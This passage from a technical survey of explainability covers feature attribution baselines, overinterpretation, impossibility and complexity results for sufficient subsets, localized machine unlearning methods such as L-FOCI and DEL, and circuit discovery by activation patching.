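3. Run the model on every copy, and give more weight $\pi_k$ to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model with few nonzero weights by minimizing $\sum_k \pi_k \big(f(x^{(k)}) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i^{(k)}\big)^2$ plus a penalty on the number or size of the weights.

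The weight $w_i$ is then the score of part $i$. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight well-known methods, including occlusion, integrated gradients and LIME, all fit a simple function to the model near the input. They differ in which inputs they count as near and in how they measure the fit's error, so two of them can explain the same prediction differently even if neither contains a mistake.

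None of these scores guarantees sufficiency. Backward selection tests for it directly by repeatedly removing the feature whose absence reduces the model's confidence least. The last features left form the candidate subset. For an image with 1,024 pixels, a full pass takes 524,800 runs of the model.

Formal search replaces the test run with a proof. It starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one by one. A feature stays free if a solver can prove that no values of the free features change the predicted class. One pass is enough to reach a minimal subset, because a strictly sufficient subset remains sufficient when more features are added.

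### The filler is also an input

A pixel that is set to black to remove it can still be evidence for or against an edge. In the three-pixel example, black on the right is evidence for an edge, and black in the middle is evidence against one. The choice of the value that replaces removed pixels therefore changes every removal-based result for the picture (0, 1, 0).

| Filler | Score without middle | Score without right | Integrated gradients, middle | Integrated gradients, right | Smallest subset that keeps the score at 0.9 |
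|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | {middle} |
| Gray (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | {middle, right} |
| White (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | {right} |

Replacing the right pixel with black changes nothing because that pixel is already black. *IG2* (2024) found the same problem in images of handwritten digits, where integrated gradients with an all-black baseline gave no attribution to pixels outside the digit. But the empty space beside a 1 helps distinguish it from a 7, so *IG2* uses images of a 7 as the reference when it explains a 1.

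In medical images, a black or gray area can look like a clinical finding, so *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) favors a counterfactual baseline, a version of the same image altered until the model would classify it differently. The difference between the two images alone highlighted many areas outside the region of interest. Integrating gradients between them also accounts for which changes affect the model's output.

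*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that scores without a baseline can't always add up to the model's output. The counterexample is a model that always outputs 5. No feature affects the output, so every score has to be 0, and the scores can't add up to 5. With a baseline, they only have to add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, which is 5 − 5 = 0. A feature explanation therefore compares the input with a baseline, and it is incomplete if the baseline isn't given.

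For language models, the features are parts of the prompt and the output is usually the probability of the model's answer. Recent methods of this kind include SPEX and ProxySPEX. Prompt ablation finds the text that the answer depended on, which may not be the text that supports it, because the model may have learned the answer in training. For example, if a prompt contains an encyclopedia article on France and asks for the capital, the model will probably give the same answer without the article. The empty subset is then sufficient, even though a reader who wanted a citation would point to a sentence in the article.

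### The overinterpretation experiments

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied backward selection to image classifiers. They called a subset of pixels sufficient if the model's confidence in its predicted class stayed above a threshold when all the other pixels were replaced with the average value over all images. They chose the average because it is presumably the least informative replacement.

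For CIFAR-10, the subsets contained on average less than 5% of the pixels at 99% confidence, or about 50 pixels of a 32 × 32 image. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster version that removes pixels in batches according to their gradients, and the average was 9.14% at 90% confidence. Many of the pixels in the ImageNet subsets lay outside the object. The subset for a pizza was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of sky.

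Four people then tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images from the 5% of pixels that backward selection had ranked highest. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full images. One of the networks, a ResNet20, got 92.5% on these subsets, the same as on full images, but 10% on random subsets of the same size.

That comparison is less surprising given that the search picked the pixels to keep the network confident. The network may also behave oddly on images that are 95% blank, since it saw none in training. Carter and colleagues addressed this second concern by training new networks only on the 5% subsets. The new ResNet20s reached 92.5% accuracy on the corresponding subsets of test images, while networks trained on random 5% subsets reached only 50%. They concluded that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the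 dataset and that a classifier can exploit these patterns without learning anything a person would recognize, which they called overinterpretation.

Another possible explanation for the retraining result is that the new network learned to identify the class from the positions of the surviving pixels. The first network's prediction determined which pixels survived, so their positions may reveal the class even if their colors do not. This would also fit the finding that three other networks trained on full images reached only 25.8% to 29.2% accuracy on subsets from one ResNet18, which itself classified them with 94.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues instead interpret the poor transfer as a sign that many different patterns in the data are sufficient for the task. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

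The heat maps of pixel locations also need careful interpretation, because the concentration of pixels along the bottom edge in the ResNet20 heat map came from how the algorithm broke ties. The batched version found a different pattern on the same dataset, and both kinds of subset were sufficient.

Averaging the predictions of several networks and hiding a random 20% of pixels during training and testing each made the subsets larger. Carter and colleagues took larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, but they considered better training data the real solution. The Alzheimer's networks that relied on the outline left by skull-stripping are a similar case.

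### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and coauthors introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), a test for saliency methods. They ranked the pixels of every image by a method's scores, replaced the highest-ranked share with the average color in both training and test images, trained a new network, and measured how far its accuracy fell. If a method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. Many popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only certain ways of averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image beat the random ranking.

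Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar blank areas, but it also changes what the test measures. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and the original network uses the first and ignores the second. A correct explanation would identify the first pixel as important. After ROAR removes that pixel from all images, the new network learns to use the second, its accuracy stays the same, and the correct explanation scores poorly. So ROAR measures whether the information in the top-ranked pixels is available elsewhere in the image. This makes it a good test of which features matter across a dataset, but a doubtful test of which features a particular network used. As Carter and colleagues point out, Hooker's team also found that small subsets of pixels are enough for high accuracy, which suggests that such redundancy is common in image datasets.

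### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) argues that for some questions, poor test results can't be fixed by any improvement within a large family of methods. The theorem behind this claim has four premises.

1. Completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline.
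2. Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score comes from its own term.
3. A rich class of models. The model may be any function from a class that can bend often enough, as neural networks can.
4. A local question. The user wants to know how the model behaves close to the input, while the baseline lies at least partly farther away.

The premises imply that a user who sees only the scores can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises.

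Even with a single feature, a score that satisfies completeness may not show whether raising the feature would raise the output. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A outputs $2x$. Model B rises with slope 4 until it reaches 3 at $x = 0.75$, then falls with slope −4 to 2 at $x = 1$. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of 2 in both. But raising $x$ to 1.1 increases A's output to 2.2 and decreases B's to 1.6. Someone who uses only this score to tell a loan applicant whether a higher value would help can't distinguish the two models. If they answer "yes" with probability $q$, they are right about A with probability $q$ and about B with probability $1-q$.

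Running the model at 1.1 helps, but adding more features doesn't, because linearity keeps their terms from changing this score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than an elaborate attribution method.

The most discussed premise is that the model class is rich. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear function. It shows that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups of features succeed on the same functions.

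Günther and colleagues extend the negative result to methods outside the original family. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label a random sample of other cases, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. Gradients are uninformative when the model may be any differentiable function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An anchor with a precision below 100% is uninformative because a deep enough tree can give any labels to a finite number of cases and still meet the stated precision. The same methods become informative when the model is known to be simple, such as a shallow tree or a function with small slopes and little curvature. The proofs are for tabular data (data in rows and columns), so their relevance to images is less certain.

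Practitioners may reply that imperfect tools are still useful. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many criticisms of explanation methods but treats them mostly as guidance for research. Günther and colleagues partly agree. They see little harm in using such methods to explore data or debug code, and worry more about legal and safety-critical uses. That seems right, because the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that the scores themselves give no assurance, but not that they usually mislead on networks people actually train.

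Over-parameterized models also raise a problem that understanding one model better cannot solve. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features, which equally good models can rank in opposite orders, as the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) do in the single-patient example. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model changes. A ranking that stays the same across models must therefore either be unfaithful to some of them or leave some pairs of features unranked. The proof takes four lines and has been verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

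The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about scores, so it does not apply to strictly sufficient subsets. If {middle, right} is strictly sufficient, the model gives the same answer for every picture that has the same values at those two pixels. However, strictly sufficient subsets are hard to compute.

### How hard it is to find the smallest subset

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast way of finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. For a co-NP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check, rather than a proposed solution. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem is probably harder than either, because even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as solving a co-NP-complete problem. *Model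 Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) classifies problems about strictly sufficient subsets as follows.

| Model | Checking a given subset | Deciding whether one of size $k$ or less exists |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear unit (perceptron) | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-complete |
| Neural network | co-NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

The search is easy for the linear unit because its features don't interact, so one can rank them by importance for the input and check whether the top $k$ are sufficient. It can be hard even for simple models that lack such a linear formula. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that the search is NP-complete for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training sample, and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete when the features are binary and three or more neighbors vote.

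Finding a minimal subset, from which no feature can be removed, is much easier than finding the smallest one. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) reports that finding one minimal subset for a decision tree takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the tree's size. Each check in the formal search follows the branches that agree with the fixed features and tests whether they all end in the same class.

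Probabilistic subsets don't have this advantage. Consider a majority vote of three yes-or-no features on the input (1, 1, 0), where the free features are 0 or 1 with equal chance. Fixing the first feature preserves the outcome with probability 3/4, but fixing the third as well lowers that to 1/2. Since adding a feature can make a subset worse, removing features one at a time may stop before reaching a minimal subset. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a minimal probabilistic subset in every case.

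Approximating the smallest subset is also hard. For neural networks with $n$ input features, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, to guarantee finding a subset at most roughly $\sqrt n$ times as large as the smallest. For 1,024 pixels that factor would be 32, though the theorem is about growth as $n$ increases, not any particular input size. All of these are worst-case results, and a search on a given model may be much faster.

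Some older hardness results in computer science need a second look because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be true, and holds that every algorithm for it takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

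$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses.

None of the results on feature subsets above depends on ETH. Those that are conditional need only P ≠ NP, which remains open. Kozachinskiy uses a stronger assumption to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish decision trees with a very small and very reliable probabilistic subset from trees where even mildly reliable subsets contain almost all features. The assumption is that no algorithm solves SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent is a power of $\log n$. The new algorithm is far too slow to refute this assumption. For a million variables, and leaving out the constants, its exponent is about 970,000, while $(\log_2 n)^2$ is about 400.

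The same holds for results about small explanations. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves that finding a small contrastive explanation is W[1]-hard for certain ensembles of decision diagrams, so a small target size probably doesn't make the search fast. This conclusion assumes FPT ≠ W[1], which *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) now uses in place of ETH. Precise lower bounds on the running time can also use a hypothesis weaker than ETH that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues consider plausible in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). This hypothesis rules out algorithms for 3-SAT that run in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

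The refutation does not speed up the search for feature subsets in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

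## Parameter subsets tied to particular inputs

Unlike the voxels of a scan, which belong to that scan, a model's parameters are applied to every input, so a parameter subset can be tied to a particular input only by how the model uses it. A parameter subset $P$ is tied to an input $z$ if its influence on the output is large for $z$ and small for most other inputs. Without the second condition, a classifier's output layer would be tied to every input, because the classifier can't make any prediction without it. For a group of inputs, one averages the influence of $P$ over the group.

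In the small network from earlier, with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and output $h_1 + 2h_2$, the output depends on different weights for different inputs. For the input (1, 2), $h_2$ is 0 and the output is 3, so deleting all three weights attached to $h_2$ doesn't change the output. For the input (2, −3), $h_1$ is 0 and the output is 10, so the three weights attached to $h_1$ can be deleted instead. For the input (2, 1), $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both nonzero, so the output depends on all six weights.

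For the input (1, 2), deleting only the weight from $x_2$ into $h_2$ changes $h_2$ to 1 and raises the output from 3 to 5, although deleting the whole group had no effect. This is one reason to select parameters in blocks, such as all the weights that lead into one intermediate value.

Pruning also selects parameters, but it keeps one subset for the whole task. A pruned network that has to handle both (1, 2) and (2, −3) needs all six weights.

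Researchers usually define a circuit on activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for a given input. To test a circuit, they replace some activations during a run and leave the parameters unchanged. Setting $h_2$ to zero affects only the current run, whereas setting its weights to zero affects every later run.

A gradient is a direction in parameter space with an entry for every parameter. For the input (2, 1), the slopes of the output with respect to the six weights are 2, 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1, so a step along the gradient changes every weight. Keeping only the largest entries gives a subset, but this requires choosing a cutoff.

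### L-CODEC and L-FOCI

Mehta, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians*, looked for tied subsets in order to unlearn a training sample $z'$ without retraining. They started from a known one-step update,

$$w' = \hat w + \frac{1}{n-1}\, H'^{-1}\, \nabla f(\hat w, z'),$$

where $\hat w$ are the trained parameters, $\nabla f(\hat w, z')$ is the gradient of the loss on the sample, and $H'$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the other $n-1$ samples. The gradient points toward a higher loss on $z'$. The inverse Hessian makes the step small in directions where the loss on the other samples curves steeply.

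If most entries of this update were zero, one could drop the corresponding rows and columns of the Hessian and invert a much smaller matrix. But computing the whole update to find the large entries would save no computation, so they must be selected first. The method does this in four steps.

1. Perturb the sample. It adds random Gaussian noise to $z'$ to make $m$ slightly different copies. This is necessary because a statistical test needs variation, and both the sample and the trained parameters are fixed.
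2. Record the activations and losses. It runs the network on every copy and stores the loss along with the activation of each slice. A slice is the set of weights leading into one neuron, or one filter in a convolutional layer.
3. Select slices. The selection procedure, L-FOCI, starts with the slice whose activation best predicts the loss. It then keeps adding the slice that explains most of what remains, and stops when no other slice adds anything.
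4. Update the selected slices. It applies the formula above to their parameters only, leaves all others unchanged, and adds random noise to make the result harder to distinguish from a model trained without $z'$.

L-FOCI uses L-CODEC to measure how much a new slice adds. L-CODEC is a version of a coefficient that Azadkia and Chatterjee introduced in 2019. The coefficient is 0 if a slice's activation carries no information about the loss beyond what the selected slices already give, and 1 if it completely determines the loss. L-CODEC estimates the coefficient from nearest neighbors. If copies with similar activations also have similar losses, the activations are informative. Many equal values slow the neighbor search, so L-CODEC adds noise that is large enough to break ties but too small to reorder distinct values.

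In the small network, tiny perturbations of (1, 2) leave $h_2$ at 0, so the loss depends only on $x_1 + x_2$. L-FOCI would select the slice for $h_1$ and stop. Near (2, 1), the output is $(x_1 + x_2) + 2(x_1 - x_2)$. With equal, independent noise on both features, the second term accounts for 80% of the variance in the output, so L-FOCI would select the slice for $h_2$ first and then the one for $h_1$.

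### The conditional-independence assumption

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all parameters. Mehta and colleagues assume that for every set $S$ of training samples there is a parameter subset $P$ with

$$f(S) \perp w_{\Theta \setminus P} \mid w_P,$$

meaning that once the parameters in $P$ are known, the others carry no further information about the loss on $S$. This is always true if $P$ contains every parameter. The real assumption is that a small $P$ will do, and it fails when the network spreads what it learned from a sample over most of its parameters. In support, Mehta and colleagues cite studies of image networks in which different filters respond to different classes, especially near the output.

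The condition is easier to satisfy when it is tested on activations instead of parameters. A network computes its loss from the last layer's activations, so once those are known, earlier slices add nothing. The last layer therefore always passes the test, wherever the network stores what it learned from the sample. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the activations form such a chain and the parameters do not. Passing the test on activations is thus rather weak evidence for the assumption about parameters.

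Redundant slices cause a different error. Suppose the network contains two copies of $h_1$, each supplying half of $h_1$'s contribution to the output. Their activations are always equal, so L-FOCI selects one copy and leaves out the other, which adds no further information. The update then changes only the selected copy, and the other keeps its half of whatever the network learned.

An over-parameterized network can also fit $z'$ exactly, in which case the gradient on $z'$ is zero and so is the update, whichever slices are chosen. Mehta and colleagues train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which prevents an exact fit and makes the Hessian easier to invert.

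Their proof about the quality of the shortcut has the same problem. It is meant to show that the gradient left on the other samples after updating selected slices differs from the gradient left after updating all parameters by an amount that shrinks as $1/n^2$. But the proof treats the average gradient as zero both with and without $z'$. If both were exactly zero, the gradient on $z'$ would also be zero, and there would be nothing to unlearn.

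### The saving in computation

In the usual notation for this method, $d$ is the number of parameters (not features, as elsewhere), $p$ is the number selected, and $m$ is the number of noisy copies. The full update takes time $O(d^3)$, the cost of inverting a $d \times d$ table. L-FOCI reduces this to

$$O(md + dm\log m + p^3).$$

The first term covers the $m$ runs of the network, the second the selection, and the third the inversion of the smaller table.

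For a network with 24 million parameters, $d^3$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$. With 1,000 copies, the first two terms total about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ (using base-2 logarithms), and inverting a block of 5,000 parameters adds $1.25 \times 10^{11}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 36 billion times less computation. In practice, one unlearning step on a network of this size took Mehta and colleagues about three minutes.

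The saving depends on $p$ staying small. At 50,000 selected parameters, the inverse alone takes more than 10 gigabytes of memory. One layer of a face-recognition network in their experiments has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, so one slice contains 25,088 parameters and two slices exceed 50,000. For this network they selected only the slice with the strongest link to the loss.

### Experiments with L-FOCI

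The cleanest test of the selection used simulated data with a known correct subset. L-FOCI found 83% of the true members in under half a second but had a false positive rate of 50%. An earlier method found 87.5% with no false positives, but took almost nine minutes.

Mehta and colleagues unlearned 1,000 random samples from a simple classifier of handwritten digits, for which computing the full Hessian was still feasible. After each removal, the gradient of the loss on the removed sample was larger with slices from L-FOCI than with the same number of random slices. They take this as a sign that L-FOCI finds the parameters that matter for the sample.

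For text, Mehta et al. fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort 110,156 contract provisions into 13 types, and then removed provisions one by one. They report how many removals the model could support before its overall performance suffered. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stricter guarantee that the result resembles a retrained model, but requires more noise.

| $\epsilon$ | Removals, "governing laws" | Removals, "terminations" |
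|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 0.01 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 21 |
| 0.0005 | 6 | 7 |

A count of this kind measures damage to the rest of the model, so a method that changed nothing would allow any number of removals. The stronger evidence is that performance on the removed type of provision fell much faster than overall performance. Similarly, in a network that recognizes 2,622 celebrities, accuracy on a removed person fell faster than accuracy on everyone else.

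Another experiment used networks that match images of the same person from different cameras. L-FOCI selected many more layers on the smaller datasets, which had about two images per person, than on the larger ones. So the size of the parameter subset tied to an input may depend on how much other data supports the same prediction.

Mehta and colleagues also tried K-FAC, a standard compact approximation of the Hessian, on a digit classifier. Validation metrics changed visibly with L-FOCI but not with K-FAC. They count this in favor of L-FOCI, though they say it needs further investigation. The comparison is hard to interpret because removing a few samples should hardly affect performance on new data.

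### DEL

L-FOCI handles one sample at a time, but deletion requests often concern many. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that networks memorize samples in a small number of neurons scattered across many layers, whereas earlier work had pointed to the last layers. They also developed example-tied dropout, a training method that steers memorization into neurons chosen in advance, which users can then discard.

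*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh et al., 2025) uses these findings to design Deletion by Example Localization (DEL) for ordinary networks. Given a set of samples to delete, DEL works as follows.

1. Score every parameter by $s_j = |\theta_j\, g_j|$, where $\theta_j$ is its value and $g_j$ is the slope of the loss on the samples to delete.
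2. Score every neuron, or every channel of a convolutional layer, by the average of its $h$ highest parameter scores.
3. Take neurons from the top of the ranking until they contain a chosen share of all parameters, usually 30%.
4. Reset the parameters of these neurons to fresh random values, and train only the reset parameters on the remaining data.

The product in the first step estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, which moves the weight by $-\theta_j$ and so changes the loss by about $-\theta_j g_j$. A weight of 2 with a slope of 0.1 scores 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 with a slope of 5 scores 0.05, whereas ranking by slope alone would put the second weight first.

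In the 2024 preprint, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared DEL with four other ways of choosing parameters. Deepest takes the layers closest to the output, and Shallowest takes those closest to the input. SalLoc ranks individual parameters by slope alone. CritMem adapts the procedure of Maini's team. For each sample, it resets the most critical channel, then the next, until the prediction becomes wrong.

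The table gives results for deleting a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, drawn either from two classes or from all ten. Each figure is the accuracy of a retrained network minus that of the unlearned one, in percentage points, so 0 is ideal. A negative figure for deleted images means the unlearned network still classifies too many of them correctly. The results for each rule use the unlearning procedure and share of parameters that worked best for it.

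| Rule | Share of parameters | Deleted images, two classes | Test images, two classes | Deleted images, all classes | Test images, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEL | 30% | 0.43 | 2.23 | 0.97 | 1.87 |
| SalLoc | 30% | −2.80 | 4.63 | −3.81 | 4.29 |
| CritMem | 16% | −1.82 | 4.86 | −2.03 | 4.36 |
| Shallowest | 25% | 1.29 | 5.88 | 3.41 | 6.43 |

Deepest is missing because, in a preliminary comparison with small budgets, resetting the last layers left the network too accurate on the deleted images. DEL's advantage is well outside the reported uncertainty on test images, but not over Shallowest on deleted images from two classes. Some methods that update every parameter kept higher test accuracy than DEL. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, DEL's test accuracy was 5.2 points below the retrained network's, compared with only 0.5 points below for ordinary fine-tuning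 of all parameters, though fine-tuning forgot much less.

Unlike SalLoc, DEL multiplies slopes by weights and selects whole channels. Neither change helps by itself. With 15% of the parameters and deleted images from two classes, SalLoc's gap on the deleted images was −7.6 points. The gap was 15.1 points with only the weights added, −12.3 with only the switch to channels, and 1.6 with both changes.

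To test whether it matters which parameters a rule selects or only how many it takes from each layer, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared each rule's selection with a random one that took the same number from each layer. At 16% of the parameters, DEL's own selection had a gap of −2.9 on the deleted images and its random counterpart had a gap of −8.6, so the choice of channels matters. But the number taken from each layer seems to matter about as much. DEL's random counterpart did nearly as well as SalLoc's own selection (−8.3), while SalLoc's random counterpart had a gap of −13.3.

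In another control, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues ranked channels by the size of their weights alone, without using the deleted images. When those images were a random tenth of the data, drawn from all classes, the gap was 1.3 points with this ranking and 0.7 with DEL's score. When they came from two classes, the gaps were 6.0 and 1.6, and computing DEL's score on the whole training set gave a gap of −2.5. The results suggest that parameters are tied to some extent to a set of images from two classes, but hardly at all to a random tenth of the data.

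### Parameters that other samples share

DEL's score measures whether parameters matter to the deleted samples but not whether they matter to others, so it covers only the first half of the definition of a tied subset. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones example by example. The damage from common unlearning methods was concentrated on certain examples outside the deletion request, because those examples shared internal representations with the deleted ones.

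Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, added the missing half to DEL. They compute the score once on the samples to delete, $s^f_j$, and once on the samples to keep, $s^r_j$, and rank parameters by

$$\max(s^f_j - s^r_j,\; 0).$$

A parameter that matters more to the retained samples now scores zero. The test used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 random images to delete. Matching each one to the most similar retained image of the same class gave 4,575 images to check for damage.

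On these similar images, DEL's accuracy was 0.31 points below that of a retrained network, and the new rule reduced the gap to 0.04, a difference of about 12 images. The gap fell more on test images, from 2.58 points to 0.64. For an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data, the gap to the retrained network fell only from 5.5 points to 5.0.

DEL had also done more damage to the retained images as a whole (0.49 points) than to the similar ones. One would expect the opposite if damage spread mainly by similarity. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the similar images are typical ones, which the network easily relearns during fine-tuning.

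Ranking parameters by the ratio of the two scores instead of their difference works badly. A parameter with scores of 0.02 and 0.001 hardly matters to either group, but its ratio of 20 ranks it above a parameter with scores of 2 and 1. After unlearning with this rule, networks remained almost 4 points too accurate on the deleted images.

Selection takes very little time. DEL took 2 minutes 57 seconds in this experiment, nearly all of it for fine-tuning, and the subtracting rule took 2 seconds longer. Retraining from scratch took 4 minutes 46 seconds, so either method saves less than two minutes on a network this small.

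### Activation patching

Activation patching looks for the components that matter to a behavior without changing any parameters. It takes two inputs, a clean one that produces the behavior and a corrupted one that does not. One runs the model on both, then runs it again on the corrupted input with one activation copied from the clean run. If the behavior returns, that activation carried information the behavior needs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a common measure of the effect,

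$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $M$ is a number that expresses the behavior, such as the score of the correct answer.

Suppose the small network again has (3, 1) as the clean input and (1, 2) as the corrupted one. The clean run has $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 2$ and an output of 8. The corrupted run has $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 0$ and an output of 3. Copying the clean $h_2$ into the corrupted run gives 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, a recovery of (7 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.8. Copying $h_1$ instead gives 4, a recovery of 0.2. So $h_2$ accounts for most of the difference in output between these two inputs, but the result could differ for another pair.

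A circuit also includes edges, the connections through which one component affects another. ACDC automates the search for these edges, starting at the output and working backward. It patches one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the behavior changes by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to those that feed into it. Each test requires a run of the model, so testing 10,000 edges takes 10,000 runs.

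When two edges are redundant, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so its result can depend on the order of the tests.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate runs with a gradient estimate. For an edge that carries the activation $h$, the estimated effect is

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\big(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}}\big).$$

This has the same form as DEL's score, but it uses the difference between two activations instead of the distance from a weight to zero. Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives all the slopes, so the number of runs no longer grows with the number of edges.

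The estimate can be far off when the slope changes between the two runs. In the example, the network computes $h_2 = \max(0, u)$ from $u = x_1 - x_2$, which is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Patching $u$ raises the output by 4. The slope of the output with respect to $u$ is 2 at the clean value, which gives an estimate of 2 × 3 = 6. At the corrupted value the slope is 0, and so is the estimate. EAP-IG, a later version, averages slopes between the two runs, as integrated gradients does. The slope is 0 for the first third of the way from −1 to 2 and 2 for the rest, so the average is 4/3, and 4/3 × 3 gives the correct 4.

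Other methods learn a mask over components or edges by gradient descent, much as one can learn a mask over pixels. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods usually find smaller circuits than patching or EAP, but their results vary with random choices and training settings.

Most of this work looks for one circuit per task and averages the scores over many prompts. Wu and Barez extended EAP-IG to single prompts, which brings circuits closer to subsets tied to an input. Circuit Tracer also works on single prompts, but first replaces parts of the model with an approximation whose units are easier to interpret. Its circuits therefore describe the approximation and may miss some of what the original model does.

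### How well circuits account for behavior

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by replacing all activations outside it with those from a corrupted run and measuring how much of the behavior remains. They test whether it is necessary by replacing the activations inside it instead. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior. This is partly because models often have several redundant pathways.

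The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares circuit-finding methods on a common set of tasks, scoring how faithfully their circuits reproduce the model's behavior. Among related benchmarks, RAVEL tests whether a method can locate the internal features for a given concept, and AxBench tests whether it can steer a model toward a given concept.

Recovery has no fixed range, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average. For example, if the clean and corrupted runs score 5.1 and 5.0, a patch that raises the score to 5.5 has a recovery of 5. Wu and Barez have proposed a version that stays between 0 and 1.

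A circuit may also contribute to many behaviors besides the target. Barez and colleagues measure this with a specificity score, which divides the circuit's effect on the target behavior by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. If switching off a group of attention heads lowers performance by 0.6 on the target and by 0.3 and 0.1 on two controls, the group's specificity is 0.6. The score depends on the choice of controls, so a circuit that scores high with two controls may score much lower with twenty.

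## Whether a behavior is stored in the parameters that were found

Suppose that switching off a parameter subset $P$ stops a language model from reciting an address it memorized. It is tempting to conclude that $P$ stores the address. But the experiment only shows that reciting the address depends on $P$. It also depends on the token embeddings, the parameters that turn words into lists of numbers, and nobody would look for the address there. Getting from dependence to storage takes further premises:

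- Specificity: ablating $P$ removes the behavior and leaves other behaviors mostly intact.
- Uniqueness: no other subset of similar size would do as well.
- Editing: changing $P$ is the best way to change the behavior.

Specificity excludes cases like the embeddings. Uniqueness matters because if several separate subsets pass the same test, it makes little sense to speak of the place where the address is stored. The editing premise is a consequence people expect from storage. It matters most in practice, because anyone who wants to correct a fact or delete private data has to decide which parameters to change.

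### Effects on other memorized data

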